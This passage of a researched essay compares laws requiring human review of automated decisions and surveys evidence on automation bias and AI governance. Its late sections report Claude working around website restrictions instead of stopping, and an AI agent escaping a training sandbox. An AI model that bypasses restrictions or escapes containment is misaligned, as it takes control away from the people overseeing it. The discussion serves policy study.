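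Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive normally binds private companies only once a country has done this, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline can't yet sue a platform for breaking the rule on suspensions.

### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human cannot corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

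In 2018, before the law existed, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors", as SmarterArticles recounts. Amazon denied that the system dismissed anyone automatically and said supervisors could override it. On the lawyer's description, Amazon would have been relying solely on the system, which the new law forbids. Even on the company's description, it might have been relying primarily on the system. The law requires somebody to corroborate each decision in that case, so a supervisor's unused power to override would not be enough.

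The law defines neither word. A manager who reads a productivity score and then glances at a personnel file could plausibly claim not to have relied primarily on the score. The standard of corroboration is also low, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. If a scanner wrongly recorded a warehouse worker as idle for an hour, the reviewer can look up the scanner's record, find an idle hour and confirm the dismissal. The law lists better sources, including witness interviews and the employee's work, but does not require the reviewer to consult any of them.

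Its rule on proof is stricter. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the law. That use can be hard to show, because an employer has to notify the employee only if it primarily relied on the system. An employer that overestimates its own independence from the system sends no notice, and the employee may never learn that software was used. An earlier bill would have required notice in advance, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even for innocuous tools.

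Employees cannot bring their own lawsuits under SB 947. The state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and they can also seek court orders and punitive damages.

### Colorado's presumption

California left vague how to tell whether a score influenced the person who saw it, and Colorado addressed that question. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved in May 2026, applies from 1 January 2027 to important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. It covers a system only if the system's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. It also lets the attorney general write presumptions to clarify that test.

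Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026, though some formal steps remained in early December. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central rule, which presumes that a system's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the result if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. An employer who says the output made no difference needs evidence, whereas the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis only had to say that the risk score had made no difference.

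Under the rules, that evidence might show that the person who decided had the authority and expertise to reach an independent view, enough time to do so, and substantial information besides the score. In the rules' example, a hiring manager interviews every candidate, studies samples of their work and also sees their scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with a record of the review, while a manager who hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else could not rebut it.

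If the presumption is rebutted, the Colorado law does not cover the system. If it stands, the employer must tell a rejected candidate within 30 days what part the system played. The candidate may ask for a human review, which the employer must complete within 45 days and without the help of AI. The reviewer must consider relevant primary evidence and may not "default to the system output". The law therefore gives candidates a right to human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and does not reserve the original decision for a human.

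Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can bring a case, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work in the first year and assumed it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. Staney adds that a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge to the law by the AI company xAI.

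### One courier under three laws

Suppose a delivery app's software flags a courier for fraud. The courier marked an order as collected while their phone's location was half a kilometre from the restaurant, a pattern common among people who steal food. But the restaurant is inside a shopping centre with poor phone signal, and its staff remember handing over the order.

| | EU directive | California's SB 947 | Colorado's law and rules |
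| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it protect a self-employed courier? | Yes | Probably not | Probably not, and it exempts fraud prevention |
| Who must decide? | A human, before any suspension | The software may not decide alone, and a human must corroborate output on which the employer primarily relies | The software may decide, with human review afterwards if the courier asks and it is commercially reasonable |
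| On what information? | Unspecified, though the human needs training and authority to overrule the software | The data behind the flag, or other supporting information | Relevant primary evidence that is available |
| Who must prove it? | The platform must give written reasons, but no special rule of proof covers the human decision | The employer, once someone shows that it used the system | The employer, if it denies that a score it saw influenced the decision |

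The American laws would probably not help the courier. SB 947 protects employees, but Californian voters decided in 2020 that app-based drivers and couriers can be independent contractors. An earlier version of the bill expressly covered "deactivation", the industry's word for closing an account, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The signed law no longer includes the word in its ban, but still uses it in the clause on proof. Colorado's law applies only to work that creates or may create an employment relationship.

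Even if the courier were an employee, California's law might not protect them, because the reviewer could open the location log, see the half-kilometre gap and treat the flag as corroborated. A reviewer in Colorado would have to look for primary evidence, which might include calling the restaurant, but the courier could already have lost weeks of pay. The European rule requires a person to make the decision before the account is suspended, but mostly doesn't specify what that person must check. A platform employee in Dublin or Lisbon could look only at the log, suspend the account and give the gap as the written reason.

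A law that combined Europe's timing, Colorado's standard of evidence and California's burden of proof would serve the courier best, but no legislature has passed one. The 2023 Amsterdam appeal ruling perhaps comes closest. Uber lost that case partly because it could not show what its reviewers had known.

### The employers' case

The October draft of Colorado's rules presumed that a tool had influenced the final decision when its output matched it. Crenshaw (2026) made the main objection to this approach on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, arguing in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that it confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools. The logic is sound, because if a tool and a careful reviewer are each right about 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in about 90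 per cent of cases with neither influencing the other.

Under the adopted wording, which Staney quotes, the first question is whether the employer saw the output, and a decision that went against the output counts as evidence in the employer's favour. This partly answers the complaint. A reviewer who agreed with the software for good reasons still has to document those reasons, but the employer has that information and the rejected candidate does not. Crenshaw also feared that the presumption would remove the incentive to have people review decisions, but that seems unlikely while a well-documented review lets an employer escape the law.

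The CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted a higher threshold, like that of California's separate privacy rules, which apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business falls outside those rules if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. On paper, this is close to what Colorado requires of an employer, but in practice Colorado presumes that the score mattered and the employer must rebut that presumption.

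Cost is harder to assess because hardly anyone has measured it. Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of the cost, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. A rough calculation for the delivery app suggests a real but bearable expense. If its software flags 1,000 couriers a day and each case takes five minutes to review, the platform needs ten or eleven people working eight-hour shifts. Calling restaurants and couriers would multiply the number of staff needed.

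Employers and governments also value consistency. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists more efficient, accurate and consistent decisions as a potential benefit of automation. A tired human reviewer may well excuse one courier and suspend another on the same facts. But a consistent method can still be wrong, as it was in Robodebt, which averaged everybody's income in the same way.

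The employers' best argument against requiring a human decision is the delay it causes in fraud cases. A courier who is stealing food can take several more orders while the flag waits for a reviewer, and the restaurants or the platform will bear the loss. A platform might reasonably want its software to freeze the account for an hour while someone looks at the case. The European directive requires a human to decide on any restriction of an account, even an hour's suspension, so the platform has to keep someone on duty whenever its couriers are working.

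## Does the human check work? Evidence from 1983 to 2026

A law that puts a doctor, an official or "a human being" in charge of a computer's output relies on that person to notice when the computer is wrong and to leave its output alone when it is right. For more than four decades, psychologists and engineers have studied whether people do this, first in control rooms and cockpits and later in offices, courts and hospitals. Most of the results are discouraging, though they depend a good deal on the person's role.

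### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators in process industries such as chemicals. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails. A failure usually means something unusual has happened, so the operator then needs more skill than average, after months or years with less practice.

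An operator who controls a plant by hand learns to make a few smooth adjustments. After years of only watching, the same person may overshoot, wait to see what happens and correct again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time for that. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

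After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it weighs more information faster than a person can, then checking its decisions as it makes them is, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task" for the operator.

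Her remedies included letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can recover. The final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training, which few employers will be eager to pay for.

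A recent medical study supports the point about practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths. In procedures done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study covered 1,443 patients but did not assign them at random, so changes in workload or in the patients may explain part of the drop.

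### Following a computer against the evidence

Automation bias leads people to make two kinds of mistake: omission errors, where they miss a problem because the computer did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction from the computer although other evidence contradicts it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on both, and Skitka's final report to NASA describes the same design in detail.

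Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator, in which they tracked a moving target, watched gauges and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map. Half had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

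Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

However, students with the computer did better overall, handling about 89 events correctly compared with 84 for the others, so the experiment is poor evidence for getting rid of the computer. It is better evidence against relying on the human check, because a student who always followed the computer would have got 88 events right, and watching the gauges therefore added less than one correct event in a hundred.

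Another experiment in Skitka's report tested remedies for automation bias on 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction or telling students that they must verify. Students who were taught about automation bias followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events that the computer had missed.

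Trained pilots, who have more at stake than students, made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, even though five other indicators were available and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

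Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots tended to remember seeing confirming signs that were not there. This is a problem for any law that relies on reviewers' own accounts, such as a judge's statement that a risk score made no difference.

### Polish clerks and Kentucky judges

In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A clerk entered the person's answers, a computer calculated the profile, and the clerk could change it. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, clerks changed it in 0.58 per cent of cases. Their reasons for not changing the profile included lack of time, fear of trouble with their superiors and a belief that the computer was objective.

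That figure limits how much good the clerks' formal power can have done, because even if every change was correct, they fixed fewer than six profiles in a thousand. It does not by itself prove rubber-stamping. If the profiles had been extremely accurate, the clerks would have been right to leave them alone. A clerk could also have got a different profile by changing an answer, which would not count as an override. The government scrapped the system in 2019.

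Judges in Kentucky instead resisted the risk score that they have had to consider when setting bail since 2011. The law favoured releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly. Over the next few years, the judges drifted back towards their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also rose, so the judges who resisted the score may have had good reason to.

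A person can therefore rely on a machine too little as well as too much, and a rule that merely gives a human the final decision does not determine which will happen. One influence is how much time the person has. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, cites an estimate that a European border guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That is longer than Cigna's doctors took, but it leaves little time to question a computer's warning. Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people only rubber-stamp the machine's decisions.

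### Reviewing advice from language models

A language model, unlike a faulty gauge, can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors cope with this in a randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, and each worked through six written cases with advice available from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. These doctors scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 85 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

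If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the doctors lost roughly 28 points on each of those cases. That is a serious loss, but they would presumably have lost more by copying the advice, so they must have rejected some of it.

Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI model. Without a biased recommendation, participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the model strongly favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made them about 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

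Both experiments used deliberately bad advice, and the best models of late 2026 would make such errors far less often. Decisions should improve as a result, but the human check may get worse, because Bainbridge's argument about attention applies most strongly when errors are rare. Some people who review AI for a living also have AI do the work for them. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a September report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

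### When review adds errors

Suppose a machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors but also wrongly overturn a share *w* of its correct outputs. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

If a benefits office handles 10,000 cases and its computer gets 5 per cent of them wrong, it makes 500 errors. Reviewers who catch 30 per cent of these fix 150. If they also overturn 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct results, they add 285 errors. The office ends up with 635 wrong decisions, so paying for the review has raised its error rate from 5 to 6.35 per cent.

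Review reduces errors only if *w* is less than *ec*/(1 − *e*). For this office the break-even point is about 1.6 per cent. It falls quickly as the machine improves:

| Machine's error rate | Break-even *w* if reviewers catch 30 per cent of errors | How many times likelier reviewers must be to overturn a wrong output than a correct one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 per cent | 7.5 per cent | 4 |
| 5 per cent | 1.6 per cent | 19 |
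| 1 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 99 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 999 |

The last column does not depend on how many errors the reviewers catch. If a machine is right 99 per cent of the time, a reviewer who is 50 times more likely to reject a bad output than a good one still does more harm than good. Skitka's students did only slightly more good than harm. They correctly handled 5.6 of the 12 events on which the computer failed, but got about 5 of the other 88 wrong.

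Counting errors this way assumes that they all matter equally. If each mistake the reviewers catch would have done ten times as much harm as each one they add, the benefits office's break-even *w* rises to nearly 16 per cent. That ratio may be realistic if the computer's mistakes leave people without rent money while the reviewers' mistakes lead to small overpayments. For an irreversible act the ratio can be enormous, and a single justified doubt like Petrov's may outweigh many needless ones. But doubting the machine can also be a fatal mistake, as it was at Überlingen.

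The formula also treats each case separately, so it leaves out the wider benefit of correcting the program. A reviewer who sees the same mistake several times can get it fixed, which helps people whose files nobody reviewed. The formula also requires a correct answer to compare decisions with, which exists for a claimant's income but not for whether a driver with poor ratings deserves to lose the work.

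### Green's two objections

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on human oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green's first objection is that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Reviewers are poor at judging which outputs are wrong, so giving them the power to override the machine often makes decisions worse. London police officers, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Several studies found that American judges were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

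Policymakers often propose explaining the machine's output to the reviewer, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Telling reviewers to weigh everything else in the file also has limits, because seeing a risk score leads people to give risk more weight without realising it.

The other objection is that human oversight makes bad systems acceptable. An agency can promote an algorithm as better than its staff and then answer criticism by pointing out that staff have the final say. If something goes wrong, it can blame the staff. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" rather than the software. The same chief had said that the software, used alone, would be wrong about 96 per cent of the time.

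The evidence for Green's first objection is strong but not uniform. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of abuse and neglect. They had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score, much as American officers in 1979 and 1980 could check their screens against other sensors. Reviewers probably do better when they have information that the machine's output did not shape. The second objection is harder to test, because nobody can count the systems that governments would have abandoned if they could not have promised a human check.

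Under Green's proposal, before using an algorithm an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win approval after public review. The Polish labour ministry would have had to test whether clerks corrected bad profiles before relying on them to do so. An agency that found its oversight did not work would have to improve the tool or give it up.

### Nine jobs for a human

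Crootof and colleagues call one common error the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a human who is supposed to make up for a machine's weakness and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both, but it also has problems of its own, such as automation bias. Crootof and colleagues advise legislators to decide first what the human is there to do, and they distinguish nine roles. The signs of failure in the last column are not from their article.

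| Role | What the person is there to do | A sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and cases that the machine does not fit | Final decisions are no better than the machine's |
| Resilience | Keep the system safe when the machine breaks down | Operators fail an emergency drill |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | The reasons merely repeat the output |
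| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Nobody ever listens to that person |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility for the outcome | The person had no power to change it |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone has acted | A signature with nothing behind it |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Approval takes a second |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | The job disappears |
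| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Users cannot get an answer |

Error rates mostly measure how well human reviewers correct mistakes. A benefits officer who doesn't improve accuracy may still be worth employing to hear claimants and explain refusals, but a legislature that wants this should require a conversation with the claimant rather than a second review of the file. A reviewer's roles can also conflict. Someone employed to slow a process down will look inefficient to a manager who measures throughput, and someone employed mainly to take the blame has a strong reason to follow the machine, because agreeing with it is easier to defend than overruling it.

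*Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020) applies a similar argument to courts and public offices. Human decision-makers there are legally expected to use discretion, so that a rule does not produce an absurd result, and to give the person affected an encounter in which they feel heard. A requirement for human oversight that provides neither risks becoming "an empty procedural shell".

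### Lobel's case for taking people out

If people often make a good machine's decisions worse, it may be better to keep them from intervening. Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that the law should sometimes require automation, and sometimes prohibit human intervention, where machines have proved safer, fairer or more accurate. On this view, it is strange that legislators insist most on a human when the stakes are highest, because human error does the most harm then.

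Lobel accuses critics of a double standard because they ask whether a machine makes mistakes, not whether it makes more of them than the people it would replace. She would compare machines and people on performance, access, opacity, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability. She would also count the harm from leaving things as they are, which people tend to overlook because it is familiar.

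One of her examples comes from aviation. At high altitude, aircraft may fly as close as 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is holding the height. This is a good example of a narrow task with a measurable result. But pilots remain on board and can disconnect the autopilot, so it is better evidence for giving a machine precedence over one function than for removing people altogether.

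The driving example is weaker. Lobel cites a US government statistic that attributes 94 per cent of serious crashes to human error, but the agency behind it cautioned against treating human error as the cause of those crashes. A crash can involve both a driver's mistake and a badly designed junction, and software could make different mistakes on the same road. A much better test is to compare injury rates for automated and human drivers in similar conditions, as Waymo has tried to do.

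The double standard is real, and the arithmetic supports Lobel wherever errors can be counted and do roughly equal harm. Her argument is less convincing for criminal sentencing, which she includes. A program may predict rearrest better than a judge, but better prediction alone does not determine how much punishment someone deserves.

### What a reviewer would need

Defenders of human review can argue that someone must be accountable for a decision, even if that person doesn't improve it. A claimant can question an official, a court can order the official to give reasons, and voters can remove the minister responsible. But Wagner's title, *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes the danger. Drivers of partly automated cars need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Holding a driver responsible for a crash that develops in three seconds assigns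 blame but doesn't make anyone safer.

A person can also refuse to carry out an unlawful instruction. An official who would do so may be valuable even after approving thousands of correct decisions, so a low override rate does not prove that this safeguard has failed. But the refusal has to affect what happens next. Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt cases, warned senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was claiming money people did not owe, yet it continued for more than two years.

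Most of the failed checks also took place under poor conditions, which a law can change. It can require that reviewers have enough time, access to information besides the machine's output, authority to disagree and protection from punishment, as the European platform work directive partly does. Green mentions another promising measure, having reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. That takes longer, but it gives them something to compare the output with.

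Reviewers may do better when they feel accountable. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect, and those who felt accountable may already have been more careful people. Green accepts that better training and design could improve oversight but doubts that they can remove the problem, because judging an algorithm's prediction is often harder than making one's own.

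### Article 14 of the AI Act

European legislators have put some of this research into law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term used in the article.

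Awareness is a modest remedy, since teaching Skitka's students about automation bias reduced only one of their two kinds of error. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of this provision, argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital can buy a well-designed system and still give its doctors only ten seconds per case. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum review time.

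When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, the final Act still requires two people to confirm the match, as the draft did, and adds that they must do so separately. Skitka found no benefit from a second crew member, but the students in that study worked together at one screen, and the second also had sums to do. Separate checks should work better, provided the second person does not know the first person's conclusion. However, EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, and those are the areas where a false match can lead to an arrest.

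Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits, on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. McClune complains that nobody has explained exactly how companies should comply or who the overseer should be, and the postponement gives regulators time to do so.

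Older systems get more leeway. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system before December 2027 needs to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes.

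## What carries over to AI and what does not

Nobody can learn from experience whether Article 14 works until it applies, so people who write rules for AI often argue from older cases. On catastrophic risk, they usually argue from nuclear technology.

### The nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of physical objects developed by governments, while AI is software that has uses throughout the economy and changes much faster, and private companies lead its development. Governments also disagree about the dangers of AI, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima made the dangers of the atomic bomb obvious.

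Hatz accepts the differences but argues that most uses of the analogy do not require a close resemblance. Some scholars borrow a model, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted the Cold War theory of mutual assured destruction to a world in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the infrastructure it would require. Others look for warnings in cases such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A plan for AI that locks in one country's lead would probably look just as unfair to its rivals.

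The history also makes bold options easier to discuss. If governments once seriously considered giving up the bomb, an international monopoly over advanced computer chips sounds less absurd. But the evidence is thin, because there has been only one nuclear age and nobody can test how different choices would have turned out.

Perry World House thinks that people overstate two of the differences. Armies absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that remain in flux for years rather than months. Private development can help, because companies' testing standards are partly public and therefore easier to cite in a treaty than those of a classified programme. The argument about slow adoption works better for armies than for AI companies, which can deploy a new model as soon as they finish training it.

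Much of this literature is about who may build or own a technology, but a monopoly over chips does not determine who may refuse a loan or fire a weapon. Whether a boundary rule would work for AI depends more on five features of the decision, the machine, and the people competing to use it.

### Naming the decision in advance

Section 224 could name the decision it reserved for humans because an interceptor does only one thing that matters. AI has many uses, but that is a stronger objection to banning the technology than to reserving a particular decision. California's law on medical claims, for example, lets only a human find that care is unnecessary, whatever software the insurer uses. Scholars of military AI also tend to favour limits on specific, well-defined capabilities over broad bans.

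Rules that reserve certain decisions for people are harder to write for AI agents that receive a goal instead of a task. Suppose a company asks an agent to organise a conference. The agent chooses a hotel, accepts its cancellation terms and decides whom to invite, and nobody could have listed all these decisions beforehand. The company can still require human approval for certain actions, such as spending more than a set sum, signing a contract or deleting records. That would catch mistakes of those kinds, but not a decision that matters for another reason, such as leaving out every speaker from one country.

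### Telling machine steps from human steps

When a launch officer turns a key, a person has clearly acted. Much office work with AI has no comparable moment. A model summarises a file and drafts a letter, an employee changes a sentence, and a second model checks the result. AI research also mixes human and AI work in this way. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, told the prime minister that companies are "now using AI to build their next models", according to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

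Hickey, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, argues from the 1987 missile treaty that designers should build in technical differences between permitted and restricted AI systems so that inspectors can tell them apart. A company could apply the same idea by giving every agent its own login, so that its records show which actions a person took. But if the model wrote the summary and chose the options, the records would show only that a person pressed "approve", not how the model influenced the decision. Colorado's presumption that a score influenced whoever saw it is perhaps the most direct legal answer to this problem so far.

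### Seeing a breach

As with autonomous weapons, inspectors have no reliable way to check limits on AI software. One possible remedy is interpretability research, which tries to translate a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods are not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that all experts would accept.

Baker, also in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early. Sastry and colleagues see the appeal of controlling chips, since few companies can make the most advanced ones, but point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Controlling chips also helps less once someone has released a trained model.

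Counting chips could help enforce a limit on training, but it can't show whether a doctor read a file before refusing a claim. A regulator needs the company's records for that, and software often keeps better records than people do, as Cigna's 1.2-second average showed. The regulator also needs the company to hand over those records intact. Byrne, a British MP, complained to the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

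### Rivals who gain by crossing the line

A market halt binds every trader on the exchange, so nobody gains by ignoring it. No authority binds states in the same way, and some withdrew from the landmine treaty when they feared an invasion. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They think a similar bargain on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

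Competition between companies may be more flexible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because they attract staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

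Voluntary limits probably work best when they put developers at little disadvantage. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". The company cites this cost as a reason for shared rules, so that cautious developers do not fall behind.

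### Whether the system stays inside the line

Older machines broke down or acted on bad data, but they did not search for another route when something blocked them. A sea mine, for example, could not look for a way around the one-hour rule. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

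Anthropic called the impact minimal. In an earlier assessment of cybersecurity incidents, it described Claude's actions as misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to conceal their actions. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The AI Security Institute, however, believes that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

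Enforcing a boundary on such systems therefore takes more than an instruction. A model may disregard an order not to use a website, but it is much harder for it to use one it cannot reach. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is closer to the coded lock on a nuclear weapon than to a written policy. But barriers also fail. Constantin reports that OpenAI's September pause followed an AI agent's escape from a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. Barriers also limit an agent's usefulness, because much of the work people want it to do requires internet access.

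### Advice that nobody refuses

Authority can also move to a machine without anyone changing a rule. Suppose a council's housing officers receive a model's ranking of applicants and have followed it in every case for two years. As with SCHUFA's score, the rules still give the decision to people. Since nobody proposed to transfer the decision, no court or councillor had an occasion to object.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose some control to systems far less capable than superintelligence. In their account, control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. For example, housing officers who know applicants only from a model's summaries have lost most of their ability to sense a problem, although they can still intervene.

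The same framework can be used to defend delegation, because losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A council that lets a model rank housing applicants may house people sooner, which was its goal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly caution that delegation alone does not prove permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The council could test whether it has kept control by having its officers rank a week's applicants without the model. If the people who knew how to do this have left, the council has little practical ability to overrule the model.

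### Agents that can buy and send

A user hands over authority faster when giving an agent access to an email account and a payment card. The agent can then send messages and spend money without asking, though the user may think of this access as a technical setting.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can act "without review or action by an individual". Two such agents can make a binding contract even if no person knew about the deal or read its terms. The official commentary treats the program as a tool, so the person who uses it is responsible for the results. The Act's drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might let programs learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

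Suppose a café owner wants four sacks of coffee from a wholesaler whose website takes orders automatically. If the owner types 40 by mistake and the site offers no chance to correct it, the owner can cancel by promptly reporting the error and returning the coffee unused. But that protection covers mistakes a person makes when using someone else's program. If the owner's AI agent orders 40 sacks by mistake, the ordinary law of mistake applies, and the order is usually harder to cancel.

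The Act is a precedent for granting authority to machines. It differs from machine precedence because the owner can switch the agent off at any time, but may still be bound by the contracts it has already made. The Act sets no limit on what an agent may spend, so an owner who wants to approve every order above $100 has to arrange that privately.

### Three proposals on one day

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister and the leaders of two AI companies published separate proposals to keep AI under human control. All three responded to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement, or to the superintelligence it might produce.

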